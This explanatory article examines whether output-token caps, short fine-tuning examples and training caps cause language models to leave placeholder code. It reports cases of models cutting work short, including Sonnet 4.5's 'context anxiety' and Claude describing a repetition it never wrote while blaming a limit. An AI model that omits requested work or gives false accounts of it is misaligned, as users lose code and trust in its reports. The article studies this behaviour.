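# Output-token caps and learned budgeting as a source of placeholder code

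## What are output-token caps and placeholder code?

Programmers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to start new programs and to change old ones. When the code is long, the model sometimes writes a comment such as "rest of the file unchanged" or "add logic here" in place of a few hundred lines. These comments are placeholder code, and many programmers call the habit of writing them "laziness".

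One popular explanation for placeholder code is that the model has learned, or is forced, to fit long answers within a length limit. But "length limit" can refer to several different limits, some of which apply while a company trains the model and others while people use it.

### Tokens, windows and caps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which is six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". As a rule of thumb, a token of English prose is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

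The context window is the most tokens a model can handle at once, input and output together, so a long prompt leaves less room for the reply. The older model GPT-3.5 Turbo had a window of 4,097 tokens, and OpenAI warns that its reply in a 4,090-token conversation will stop after six tokens.

A serving cap is a separate limit on how many tokens a provider or tool lets a model write in one response, even if the context window has room for more. The provider sets a maximum for each model, and a developer can set a lower one for a given request. OpenAI calls this setting `max_output_tokens` and offers no setting for a minimum. Setting a cap differs from asking for "about 80 words" in the prompt because the cap is an instruction to the software that runs the model, rather than to the model itself.

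Most responses end before reaching either limit because the model produces a special end token, which has some probability of coming up at every step. The model learns from training examples when to produce this token, and it can learn to do so too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of image captioning, collects earlier findings of both errors: translation models that stopped too soon, and captioning models, trained on long captions, that continued after they had covered everything relevant. A model can also acquire something like a sense of length without anyone setting a cap. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained with an end token against otherwise identical ones trained without it. In the networks trained with the token, internal states tracked how much had been written, in a way that made the networks worse at outputs longer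 than their training examples.

If a response reaches the cap before the model produces the end token, the software cuts it off. This is called truncation, and it is easy to count because providers report it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, lists `end_turn` for a response that Claude completed, `max_tokens` for one that hit the limit in the request, and `model_context_window_exceeded` for one that filled the context window. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in model-written text, used a budget of 7,168 tokens, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out in 12.3% of responses. The share was 26.1% for Go and 2.2% for shell scripts, probably because the model wrote much longer answers in wordier languages. The other models stayed below 1% overall.

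The value `end_turn` is no guarantee that the code is all there, however. A file with a placeholder in the middle gets it too.

### The 4,096-token example

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists 8,192 tokens as both the context window and the maximum output, so a prompt and its reply shared the same space, with no separate lower cap on output. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with a context window of 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 300 pages of text in one prompt. The announcement didn't include the output limit, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists as 4,096 tokens.

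Some developers discovered the output cap by running into it. In a forum thread, *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*, one developer describes requesting 6,000 tokens, "a reasonable amount given the 128K token limit", and getting an error message. Prokopp (2023) reported later that month that long answers broke off at 4,096 tokens, mid-sentence or even mid-word. Newer models have far higher caps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 64,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*.

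Suppose a programmer wants a 600-line file back in full with a few changes. Assume 10 tokens a line, which is about 40 characters by OpenAI's rule of thumb for English (real code will vary). The file then takes 600 × 10 = 6,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo can easily read the file, which fills less than 5% of its window, but it can't return all of it in one response. It would reach the output cap at about line 409, or earlier if the response opens with an explanation.

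GPT-4 Turbo's new cap let it rewrite existing files at least as long as those GPT-4 could rewrite, because GPT-4 had to fit the file in its window twice, once as input and once as output. No file longer than 4,096 tokens could fit both times, and 6,000 tokens of input left at most 2,192 for the reply, or about 219 lines. The cap did reduce how much new code the model could write in one reply. After a 200-token prompt, GPT-4 had room for 7,992 tokens, enough for all 600 lines, while GPT-4 Turbo had room for 4,096.

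A coding tool can also avoid the problem by requesting edits instead of the whole file. It can request a search-and-replace block, which holds only the old lines and the new ones, or a diff, the standard notation for changes between two versions of a file. The form in which a tool requests changes is its edit format, which strongly affects the required length, the number of tokens a complete answer needs. A three-line correction to the 600-line file takes 6,000 tokens as a whole file and perhaps 100 as a search-and-replace block.

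### Four kinds of incomplete code

Suppose the 600-line file handles a shop's orders. It contains a function that applies discounts, then one that issues refunds, then one that cancels orders. The programmer asks for the complete file with the discount calculation corrected and a new function added to export orders to a spreadsheet. The answer can fall short in four ways.

Truncation leaves a file that breaks off wherever the cap happened to fall:

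```python
def refund(order):
    if order.paid:
        order.balance = order.bal
```

An unchanged-code placeholder is a comment that stands for existing code which the model did not copy out again:

```python
def apply_discount(order, rate):
    order.total = order.total * (1 - rate)
    return order

# ... rest of the file unchanged ...
```

An unwritten-code placeholder stands for new code that the programmer asked for and did not get:

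```python
def export_csv(orders, path):
    # TODO: write one row per order
    pass
```

Silent omission leaves code out with nothing to mark the gap. Here the refund function, which used to stand between these two, has vanished:

```python
def apply_discount(order, rate):
    order.total = order.total * (1 - rate)
    return order

def cancel(order):
    order.status = "cancelled"
```

From here on, elision means leaving code out and marking the gap with a comment. The term covers both sorts of placeholder but neither of the other two failures. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, an article from the makers of the open-source coding tool Aider, quotes examples of both sorts, with "…include original method body…" replacing code that already existed and "…add logic here…" replacing code that did not.

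When a placeholder stands for unchanged code, a person who still has the original file can put the missing lines back in a minute, though a tool that saves the answer straight over the file will destroy them. When it stands for code that was never written, there is no original to copy from. Placeholders for unchanged code are also better evidence of length limits. Copying old code takes many tokens and very little skill, so a model that skips it may well be saving space. A model that leaves out a new function may equally have been unable to write it.

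For unwritten code, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a usefully exact definition. It counts a function as incomplete if the body is empty, if it only raises an error along the lines of "not implemented", or if it returns a value next to a comment that puts the work off. A function that merely returns a constant does not count, since that may be what the programmer wanted. (This is a little wider than a placeholder comment, because an empty body need not contain one.)

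Users encounter both marked and unmarked gaps in generated code. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), 16 participants worked through 48 tasks with the code generators GPT-Engineer and GitHub Copilot. In seven tasks, the tool left some or all of the code blank. One participant got the comment "Implement AJAX request to update the size" in place of the code for that request, which is a call from a web page to its server. In 12 tasks, whole files that the program needed were missing. The programs were small enough that a length limit is not the obvious cause, and many of the participants' prompts were also incomplete.

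Silent omission is the hardest of the four to catch, because a search for suspicious comments will miss it. Aider's benchmark, in which a model has to move a function out of a class, detects it by counting the elements of program structure in the function before and after the move. A large drop means that code is missing, with or without a comment. Outside code, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tracked the damage models did to documents over repeated rounds of editing. Deletion made up 70–73% of the damage for the weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mostly put in wrong content instead. These figures are shares of the damage, not rates of deletion, but they suggest that counting placeholders alone would miss a good part of what models leave out.

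### Three causal claims

People who blame length limits for placeholders are usually making one of three claims, and often all three in the same breath.

The simplest explanation is that the serving cap itself causes elision. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 3.5 Turbo is Lazy when Generating Code*, one user complained of laziness, and another pointed to the 4,096-token limit and advised working in smaller sections or one function at a time. That is sound advice for avoiding truncation, but it doesn't fully explain elision. The software enforces the cap by counting tokens and stopping at the limit, and a placeholder at line 20 appears long before then. If the cap causes that placeholder, it must also affect the output in some other way. The same thread quotes OpenAI's description of its next version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" and still had an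 output limit of 4,096 tokens. Whether or not that version succeeded, OpenAI evidently thought it could reduce elision without changing the cap.

Another proposed cause is supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If the examples are all short, the model may acquire a learned length ceiling, a limit on the length of its answers that no software enforces. *LongWriter* (2024) found such an effect in prose. Training the same model on examples with a higher maximum length increased the length of its longest outputs proportionally. Some users have guessed at something similar for code. In the thread *Why does Chatgpt not understand "send no placeholder" when coding?*, one suggests that OpenAI fine-tuned its model to give the shortest possible "complete" answer, but this is speculation about private training data. Even if it is right, a length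 ceiling explains only why an answer is short, not why it contains a comment that stands in for code, when the model could have stopped early or dropped a function.

The remaining claim concerns reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a test suite, a person or another model. Long attempts take a lot of compute, so developers often set a training cap, the most tokens that the model may write in one attempt. An attempt that reaches the cap is cut off and usually scores badly, however good it was until then, while a shorter attempt that finishes has a chance of scoring well. Over many thousands of attempts, the model may develop learned budgeting, a trained tendency to shorten an answer so that it finishes within the expected limit. *DUET* (2026), a paper on using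 tokens efficiently in such training, cites earlier work in which fixed caps penalised coherent but unfinished reasoning in the same way as wrong answers, and pushed models towards "premature low-effort outputs". That evidence is about chains of reasoning, and the claim is more complicated for code because a test suite that runs the missing function will fail a placeholder as well as a truncated file.

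All three explanations could be true together, but each implies a different remedy: a higher serving cap, longer example answers, or a longer training cap.

### Four predictions

If length limits cause placeholder code, at least some of the following should hold.

1. *Elision rises as the required length nears the cap.* There is already code evidence of a rise with length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMigrate*, had GPT-4o translate parts of the Linux operating system from the language C into Rust, and counted a translation as "lazy" if it skipped or replaced any substantial block of code, with or without a comment. The rate was 1.67% for pieces under 200 lines and 47.4% for pieces of about 700. That is a steep climb, but Liu and colleagues did not vary the cap, and a model that simply copes badly with long tasks would produce the same curve. The telling result would be a rise that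 comes later when the cap is higher.

2. *Models with the same cap elide alike.* This follows from the claim about the serving cap, provided that the models get the same tasks in the same edit format. If two models with 4,096-token caps differ widely on a task that needs 3,000 tokens, the cap cannot be what separates them. Their training might be.

3. *Raising only the serving cap changes little if the habit is learned.* Here the model stays exactly as it was and the provider or the developer changes one number. Truncation should fall at once, whichever claim is right. If the placeholders disappear as well, the serving cap was responsible for them. If they stay, the cause lies in the model or in the way the tool puts the request. It is the cleanest of the four tests, and the cheapest.

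4. *Models trained with longer caps elide less at the same required length.* This one follows from the claim about reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on longer examples should have a similar effect. It is also the hardest to check on commercial models. Their developers seldom publish training caps, and a newer model with a longer one will differ from its predecessor in a great many other ways, any of which might have cured the habit. A proper test would train two copies of one model, identical except for the cap, and then ask both for the same 600-line file.

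## Can a model respond to a limit it is not told about?

A serving cap is an instruction to the software that runs a language model, so the cap alone can't make the model plan a shorter answer. A model can write a placeholder because of a cap only if information about the cap reaches it first, either in the text it reads or through training.

### How a server enforces a cap

A developer's request to a model has two parts. One is text for the model to read, such as the instructions and the file to change. The other is settings for the server, including the cap, which Anthropic's interface calls `max_tokens`. The server normally gives the model only the text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The server keeps count of the tokens and stops when the model produces the end token or the count reaches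 `max_tokens`.

If a programmer sends the same prompt twice, first with a cap of 500 tokens and then with a cap of 50,000, the model receives the same input both times, so the probabilities for the first 500 tokens are the same. If a placeholder has a 10% chance of appearing in those tokens under the high cap, it has a 10% chance under the low one. The two answers may still differ, because the server usually picks tokens partly at random. The low cap affects only what would have come after token 500. It may even prevent placeholders by ending an answer before the model reaches them.

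Anthropic's *Sampling responses from Claude beyond the max tokens limit* (2024) gives an example in prose. The cap was 4,096 tokens, and the request was for five stories of at least 1,000 words each, which would take roughly 6,700 tokens. Claude finished four stories and broke off mid-sentence in the fifth. The finished stories averaged under 800 words, shorter than requested (models are bad at counting their own words). But the fifth story has no ending, so Claude wasn't writing to fit the cap.

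Coding tools can impose output caps below the model's maximum. In the forum thread *Antigravity caps all models at 64k output tokens*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that it stopped Claude Opus at 65,535 tokens, about half of what Anthropic allows. The user complained of truncation, saying that Opus "gets killed mid-output" on large jobs.

### How a limit can get into the text

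The most direct way to tell a model about a limit is to state it in the prompt. A user can ask for an answer of under 4,000 tokens, and a tool can add a similar request that the user never sees. The model can then try to stay within the limit, though it may not succeed.

Some tools deliberately tell the model its limit and keep the number up to date. These tools mostly run agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and making edits. Bernstein is one such tool. Its documentation page *Task budgets countdown* explains that an agent without a countdown "has no way to know it is about to be killed", so it starts on another file and Bernstein shuts it down. Bernstein therefore begins every message to the agent with a line giving the tokens left, for instance 18,420 of 64,000.

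Anthropic has offered a similar feature since March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer can give Claude a total for a whole task, and the server then inserts a running countdown into the conversation. The count includes Claude's reasoning, its tool calls, the results that come back and its final answer. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

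| Request | Tokens Claude writes | Tokens of new tool results | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 81,000 |

The countdown is advisory, and Claude can overrun it. `max_tokens` remains the enforced limit and is independent of the countdown's budget. One of Anthropic's code samples sets a budget of 64,000 tokens and a `max_tokens` of 128,000, and the countdown tracks only the budget. If `max_tokens` alone could make Claude pace itself, Anthropic probably would not have needed to build a second limit.

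A task budget is designed to make Claude budget its tokens so that it can "finish gracefully", by summarising its findings, for example, instead of stopping in the middle of an action. The feature is a poor way to test whether such budgeting also produces placeholders in code at the old limits, because the smallest budget that Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, more than three times what the 600-line file needs.

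A limit can also reach the model through its training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which by now includes documentation listing output caps, and forum threads in which people complain about them. A model might pick up from these that chatbots run out of room at around 4,000 tokens, and then write as though that applied to it, whatever its real cap. This is plausible but hard to check, because companies rarely publish their training data. (Developers can also train the habit directly, by penalising a model for exceeding a budget.)

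### What happens after a cut-off

Tools can also notify a model of a limit after the model reaches it. Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, has an unusually well-documented procedure for this.

Qwen's *Adaptive Output Token Escalation Design* begins with a cost problem. Every request reserves space on the server's processors in proportion to `max_tokens`, whether or not the response uses it. Qwen Code used to set the cap at 32,000 tokens, but 99% of responses were under 5,000, so most of that space sat idle. The new default is 8,000, which cuts the reservation to a quarter and truncates less than 1% of responses. For those, Qwen Code has a series of fallbacks:

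| Step | What Qwen Code does | New text that the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Throws the partial answer away and sends the same request with a much higher cap | None |
| Continue, up to three times | Keeps the partial answer and asks for the rest | The partial answer and an instruction to resume directly |
| Last resort | Rejects the unfinished edit | An instruction to split the work into smaller parts |

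The retry's cap is the model's own maximum, which Qwen lists as 131,072 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65,536 for the Qwen3 models. Qwen considered doubling the cap at each attempt instead, but the model would have to start again every time. For a 60,000-token answer, attempts capped at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 would generate 116,000 tokens in total. Going from 8,000 straight to the maximum generates 68,000.

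During the retry, the model cannot tell that anything went wrong, because it reads the same request as before and only the output-token cap on the server has changed. It first sees evidence of a cut-off when it receives the continuation message.

The last resort, "write skeleton first, then edit incrementally", matters most for placeholder code. A skeleton is a program whose functions are named and laid out but not yet filled in, so a model following this instruction writes placeholders that later edits are meant to replace. If the session ends before those edits, or the model misses some of them, the programmer gets a file with gaps. The serving cap would then have caused the placeholders indirectly, through a plain-English instruction.

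That should rarely happen at Qwen Code's default settings. The 600-line file, at about 6,000 tokens, fits under the first cap. If each continuation has the same cap as the retry, Opus 4.6 could write 4 × 131,072 = 524,288 tokens before the last resort, or about 52,000 lines at 10 tokens a line. An error during a continuation would trigger the last resort sooner. A cap set by the user might too, because Qwen Code doesn't raise it. With a user-set cap of 4,000 tokens, a 500-line file could be enough to trigger the last resort.

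### Continuing an answer by prefill

A developer can also get past a cap without telling the model about it. A prefill is the opening of a reply, written by the developer, which the model continues as if it were its own. Anthropic's guide to sampling beyond the limit uses a prefill to finish a truncated answer. The developer resends the original prompt with the partial answer as the prefill, and the model continues from the last word. The cap applies to each response separately, so the continuation can use the full number of tokens again.

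With a 4,096-token cap, the 600-line file would take two requests. The first returns 4,096 tokens, the second returns the remaining 1,904 or so, and the developer joins them. In principle, the result is what the model would have written without a cap, because its input at every step is the same. The developer pays for the first 4,096 tokens again as input to the second request, and the whole file still has to fit in the context window.

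A prefill can't repair a placeholder. If the model wrote "rest of the file unchanged" at line 20 and then ended its answer, there is nothing to continue.

From the Claude 4.6 models on, a request that ends with a prefill returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Anthropic suggests instead sending a message that tells Claude its previous response "was interrupted", quotes the end of it and asks Claude to continue. Where a delay doesn't matter, it suggests trying again. The message does the same job as a prefill, but it also tells the model about the interruption. Whether that makes the rest of the answer shorter is an open question, which would be easy to test on the older models that accept both methods.

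### Mistaken beliefs about output limits

A model may also act on a limit that doesn't exist. In *llm-claude-3 0.4.1*, Simon Willison (2024) describes updating the tool he maintains for using language models from the command line, after Anthropic raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output cap from 4,096 tokens to 8,192. To check that the update worked, he needed a response longer than the old cap, and getting one was the hardest part of the job.

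At one point he asked Claude to repeat a long message ten times. Claude agreed, and warned that it might reach its output limit. It then wrote, in the third person, that "the assistant then proceeded to repeat the entire previous message", without repeating any of it, and apologised for having reached the limit of what it could include in one response. The whole reply is about 200 words, or some 270 tokens, which is around 3% of the real cap.

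Like a placeholder, the sentence about "the assistant" describes the missing text and takes its place. Claude gave a length limit as the reason, so the exchange looks like good evidence that a false belief about limits can cause a model to omit text.

That reading has two problems. Willison had just told Claude that the exercise was meant to find its length limit, so he had already introduced the idea of a limit. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may also be wrong. Claude may have skipped the repetition for another reason, such as having few examples in its training data of anyone repeating a long text ten times, and then produced a plausible but false explanation.

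Willison eventually got 6,162 tokens from the same model, about 50% more than the old cap, by asking for a document in French, then Spanish, then English again, and adding "absolutely no summaries!" If Claude did have a mistaken estimate of its limit, a different task and a firm instruction were enough to overcome it.

### Mistaken beliefs about the context window

The evidence is better for the context window. It fills up over a long task with every file the model opens and every reply it writes, whereas an output cap starts afresh with each response.

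A reply can be as long as the output cap or the space left in the context window, whichever is smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and a maximum output of 64,000, so the cap is the smaller limit until the conversation reaches 136,000 tokens. After that, the space left in the window is smaller, and at 190,000 tokens only 10,000 remain. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, many newer Claude models have a window of a million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

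Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the models that Anthropic tells about the context window. At the start of a conversation, the server inserts a line with the window's total size in tokens. After each tool call, it adds another with the running count, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. These lines contain nothing about `max_tokens`.

In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that Devin's scores on Cognition's own end-to-end tests rose 12%. But Cognition's researchers also found that as its context window filled up, the model began to summarise its work and hurry its decisions, which they called "context anxiety". In their account, quoted by Fortune (2025), Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated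 how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

That is puzzling if the server was supplying the correct number. One possible reason is that updates come only after tool calls, so the model has to estimate its usage in between. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg's short thread about Cognition's findings, suggests that the summarising came from training. Kellogg, who was guessing from outside Anthropic, thought it sounded as though the company had trained the model on the habits of its own coding agent, Claude Code.

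Cognition switched to a version of Sonnet 4.5 with a million-token window but stopped using it at 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts went away. Anthropic's documentation suggests why, since the token total that the server sends to the model is the size of the window available to the request. At 180,000 tokens into a task, the remaining count would previously have been 20,000. With the larger window it would be 820,000, although Devin would still stop at 200,000.

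This is the closest thing to an experiment on the question. Raising the limit that the model could read about fivefold changed its behavior, even though the enforced limit stayed the same. The evidence about placeholders is indirect, because Cognition was describing tasks that the model hurried or abandoned, which need not leave a placeholder comment behind. The quoted passages also contain no counts. They do support the general idea that a model can cut its work short because of a limit that it has read about or imagines.

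### Do newer models still do this?

In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic reports seeing the same behaviour in its own tests. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Compaction, a common way to make room in the window, replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. That wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 on long coding tasks, so Anthropic had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one.

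The next model Anthropic tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't need the fresh starts, so Anthropic dropped them and ran it in one continuous session. The March post describes the early wrapping-up as "largely removed", and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as gone.

Opus 4.5 may have stopped rushing because its training was different, or because it wasn't told how much room it had left. Anthropic's documentation lists four models that get the running count (Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5), and Opus 4.5 isn't one of them. Running Opus 4.5 with a countdown and Sonnet 4.5 without one would help to separate these explanations.

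Anthropic has since stopped inserting the count for most of its newer models, including Opus 4.7 and its successors, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5. Developers can usually set a task budget if they want these models to pace themselves. In its prompting guide, Anthropic still warns that Claude may try to wrap up as it nears the context window limit, even in tools that can free up space during a task. For these tools, it recommends telling Claude that the window will refresh and that it should "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

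The guide also lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the topics of a separate page on Haiku 5.5, a model that gets no automatic count. If Haiku 5.5 stops early without a countdown in its prompt, the countdown can't be the reason. Cognition seems happy with the newer models. Anthropic's July 2026 customer story, *Working at the frontier*, presents Cognition as trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, but a vendor's marketing is unlikely to mention unfinished tasks.

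### Can a model tell how long its code will be?

To plan its answer, a model needs to know the limit and have some idea, early on, of how long the answer will be. Ordinary training does not teach models to estimate length well, at least for code.

*Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding et al., 2024) studies a task in which a model reads the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. The model has to stop exactly where its code meets the code that follows. In ordinary training it learns only to predict the next token, so the end token is the only direct training signal in each example about when to stop.

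Many tests of this skill trim the model's answer, for instance to the number of lines in the correct one, which hides the problem. When Ding and colleagues stopped trimming the answers of four coding models on a test of 17,720 gaps, all four did worse. The average score of the smallest, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, fell from 52.9% to 47.7%, and that of StarCoder2 7B fell from 59.7% to 56.5%.

They then trained the models further to predict both the next token and the fraction of the missing code still to come. If the missing part is *M* tokens long and the model has reached token *t*, the correct fraction is (*M* − *t*)/*M*, so at the second token of five it is 3/5. Compared with the same further training without the extra prediction, this raised DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's untrimmed score from 47.7% to 50.0%, but that of the larger DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B only from 61.4% to 61.9%. The biggest relative gain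 on any of their tests was 24%. So models can learn to predict further ahead, and next-token training alone had not fully developed this ability.

These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and today's leading models may well plan better. The trimming also removes extra code from the end of an answer, so the errors it hid came from writing too much, which is the opposite of leaving code out.

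Even so, budgeting is difficult near the start of a file, because a small error in estimating how much remains can greatly change the expected length. If a model has written *t* tokens and estimates that a fraction *r* of the answer remains, it expects a total length of *t*/(1 − *r*). After the first 100 tokens of a 6,000-token file, the correct value of *r* is about 0.983. A model that estimated 0.975 would expect a total of 4,000 tokens, so an error of less than one percentage point would make the file seem to fit under a 4,096-token cap. A model that inserts a placeholder at line 20 to save space would need either a very good estimate or a habit that doesn't depend on estimating length.

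A model can predict the length of its answer much more easily when the programmer wants a small change to an existing file than when the programmer wants a new function. The existing file is in the prompt, and the edited version will be about the same length. If models do shorten code to fit a limit they have read about or learned, the effect should be clearest in these edits, as placeholders for unchanged code.

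## How does fine-tuning on short answers limit a model's length?

Supervised fine-tuning on short answers can teach a model a length limit even if it has never read about one, because each example answer shows it where to stop as well as what to write. Most of the evidence for this comes from essays and stories, with some from mathematical reasoning and very little from code.

### How a model learns to stop

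In fine-tuning, the model reads a request and the start of an example answer, then predicts the next token. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the example. A 500-token answer gives the model 501 predictions to learn from. The correct prediction is more text for the first 500 and the end token for the last.

Small errors in the end token's probability matter a great deal in long answers. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of stopping at every token. Its answers will average about 1,000 tokens, and its chance of getting through the 6,000 tokens of the 600-line file is 0.999^6000, or about 0.25%. If the chance of stopping falls to 0.01% per token, the model gets through the file 55% of the time. (Real models are much likelier to stop after a concluding sentence than in the middle of one, so this is only a rough picture.)

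Suppose no fine-tuning example is longer than 1,000 tokens. The model then sees many examples of continuing from token 300, but none of continuing from token 1,500. Every example that gets close to 1,000 tokens ends soon after, so a model that tracks its position can learn to end its answers around that length. It can also learn the structure of short answers, such as giving each point one paragraph and then concluding.

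*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* measured how much of the difficulty with long outputs comes from stopping too soon. In one test, small networks were trained to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of at most 24 actions. On longer lists, the typical network got 8% exactly right. When the researchers blocked the end token and stopped each list at the correct length, the figure rose to 46%. Blocking the end token also more than doubled the very low score of a translation model trained on sentences of about 10 tokens or fewer, but in that test the researchers used whichever stopping point scored best.

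Image captioning gives a similar result. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, a model trained on short captions wrote about 10 words per image. The researchers then trained it to make the end token less likely, without showing it any longer captions, and its average rose to about 29 words. The model could therefore already write longer captions before the extra training. Most of the added detail was relevant, but the model also described more things that weren't in the picture.

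### Removing long examples or cutting them short

Long examples take a lot of memory to train on, so developers often set a maximum length. What the model learns depends on what they do with the examples that exceed it. With a 6,000-token answer and a 4,096-token maximum, there are three options:

| What the developer does | What the model sees | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the example | Only answers that end within 4,096 tokens | Stop before 4,096 tokens |
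| Cuts it at 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens of text and no ending | Keep going |
| Cuts it and adds an end token | An answer that ends in mid-sentence | Any point may be the end |

*s1* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, provides the clearest test of what happens when training examples are cut off at a maximum length. Each example was a long piece of reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers trained one model with a maximum of 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of the examples, and another with a maximum of 32,768, which cut off none. On a set of competition problems, the first model reasoned for 20,721 tokens on average and got 30% right, while the second reasoned for 6,984 and got 50% right. The researchers attribute the difference to the missing answers, which left the first model with less practice at finishing its reasoning and giving an answer.

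The size of the effect presumably depends on how many examples the maximum affects. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) compared maximums of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens and found that the two models wrote answers of about the same length.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) argues, without testing this experimentally, that stray end tokens in training data can teach a model that a translation might end anywhere, even before the first word. It quotes faulty examples from translation data, including a whole German clause translated into English as only the word "And".

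A report that a company "trained on at most 4,096 tokens" doesn't show that its model learned to stop there. If the company just cut long examples off at that limit, the model may have learned to ramble.

### The 2024 experiment

*LongWriter*, a study from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, tested what happens when developers remove the long examples. The researchers first asked eight models for articles on subjects such as the Roman Empire, with each prompt stating a required length between 1,000 and 30,000 words. All eight reached their limit at around 2,000 words. The researchers had set every serving cap as high as it would go and checked that no answer reached it, so the models were ending their own answers.

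To find the cause, the researchers took GLM-4-9B, a Zhipu model that had not yet been through fine-tuning, and 180,000 of the example chats that Zhipu used for its own chatbot. They made three training sets by removing answers above a certain length, and trained a copy of the model on each:

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
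| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Raising the limit on training answers from 1,000 words to 2,000 added only about 3,400 examples, or 1.9% of the data, but the longest outputs doubled. The 500-word result is harder to interpret, because removing 28% of the examples probably changed the mix of topics too. That model also produced outputs of up to 600 words, so the limit is approximate. GLM-4-9B's pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from ordinary documents, had included far longer texts, but that evidently wasn't enough to make it write long answers.

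The evidence comes from one model with three limits, but the effect is large. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, an 1,800-word ceiling is about 2,400 tokens, or 240 lines of code at 10 tokens a line. If that ceiling carried over to code, the model would stop well short of both line 600 and a 4,096-token serving cap.

GPT-4 Turbo may have had a ceiling of this kind. In a second test, the researchers scored answers for length, giving 100 for exactly the requested length and 0 for less than a third of it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.3 on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words. Its serving cap can't account for such a low score, because the cap allows about 3,000 English words, and an answer of that length would have scored 83 even on a request for 4,000.

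### Adding long examples

If missing examples cause the ceiling, supplying them should raise it. No available model could write the very long answers needed in one go, so *LongWriter* had GPT-4o plan each answer with a word count for each paragraph, then write the paragraphs one at a time while reading everything it had written so far. This produced 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words.

The researchers added these examples to the 180,000 ordinary chats and trained GLM-4-9B again, along with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After this training, both models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GLM-4-9B scored 80.3 for length with the extra examples and 0 without them. Fewer than 100 of the examples exceeded 20,000 words, which is consistent with the models' new upper limit.

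During fine-tuning, developers can average the model's errors within each answer first, and then across answers. But this gives each token in a 10,000-token answer a twentieth of the weight of a token in a 500-token answer. The researchers found that this made the model worse at long tasks, so they gave every token equal weight. A company that averages within each answer first could weaken the effect of the long examples in its data.

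Fine-tuning on long examples doesn't always work, either. In another run, the researchers took 6,000 long texts from pretraining data and had a model invent a request that each text might answer. GLM-4-9B still scored 0 on the longest requests. They attributed this to messy web text and to invented requests that didn't resemble real ones.

Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) got better results with the same general method after adding a length requirement to each request (*Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*). On their own test, the method raised the length score of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B from 3 to 58 out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 2 to 19, and the model often repeated itself. Long examples seem to help most when the request clearly asks for a long answer.

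### How many long examples does a model need?

*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70.9% of the requests in the 6,000 examples didn't specify a length. Others specified one that the answer missed by a wide margin. For example, a request for a 50,000-word vampire romance got an answer of about 16,000 words. Removing both kinds left 666 examples.

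They then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, which had already been through ordinary fine-tuning as a chatbot:

| Training examples | Length score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| All 6,000 long examples and 6,000 ordinary ones | 52.8 |
| The 666 alone | 70.4 |
| The 666 and about 13,000 ordinary ones | 75.6 |

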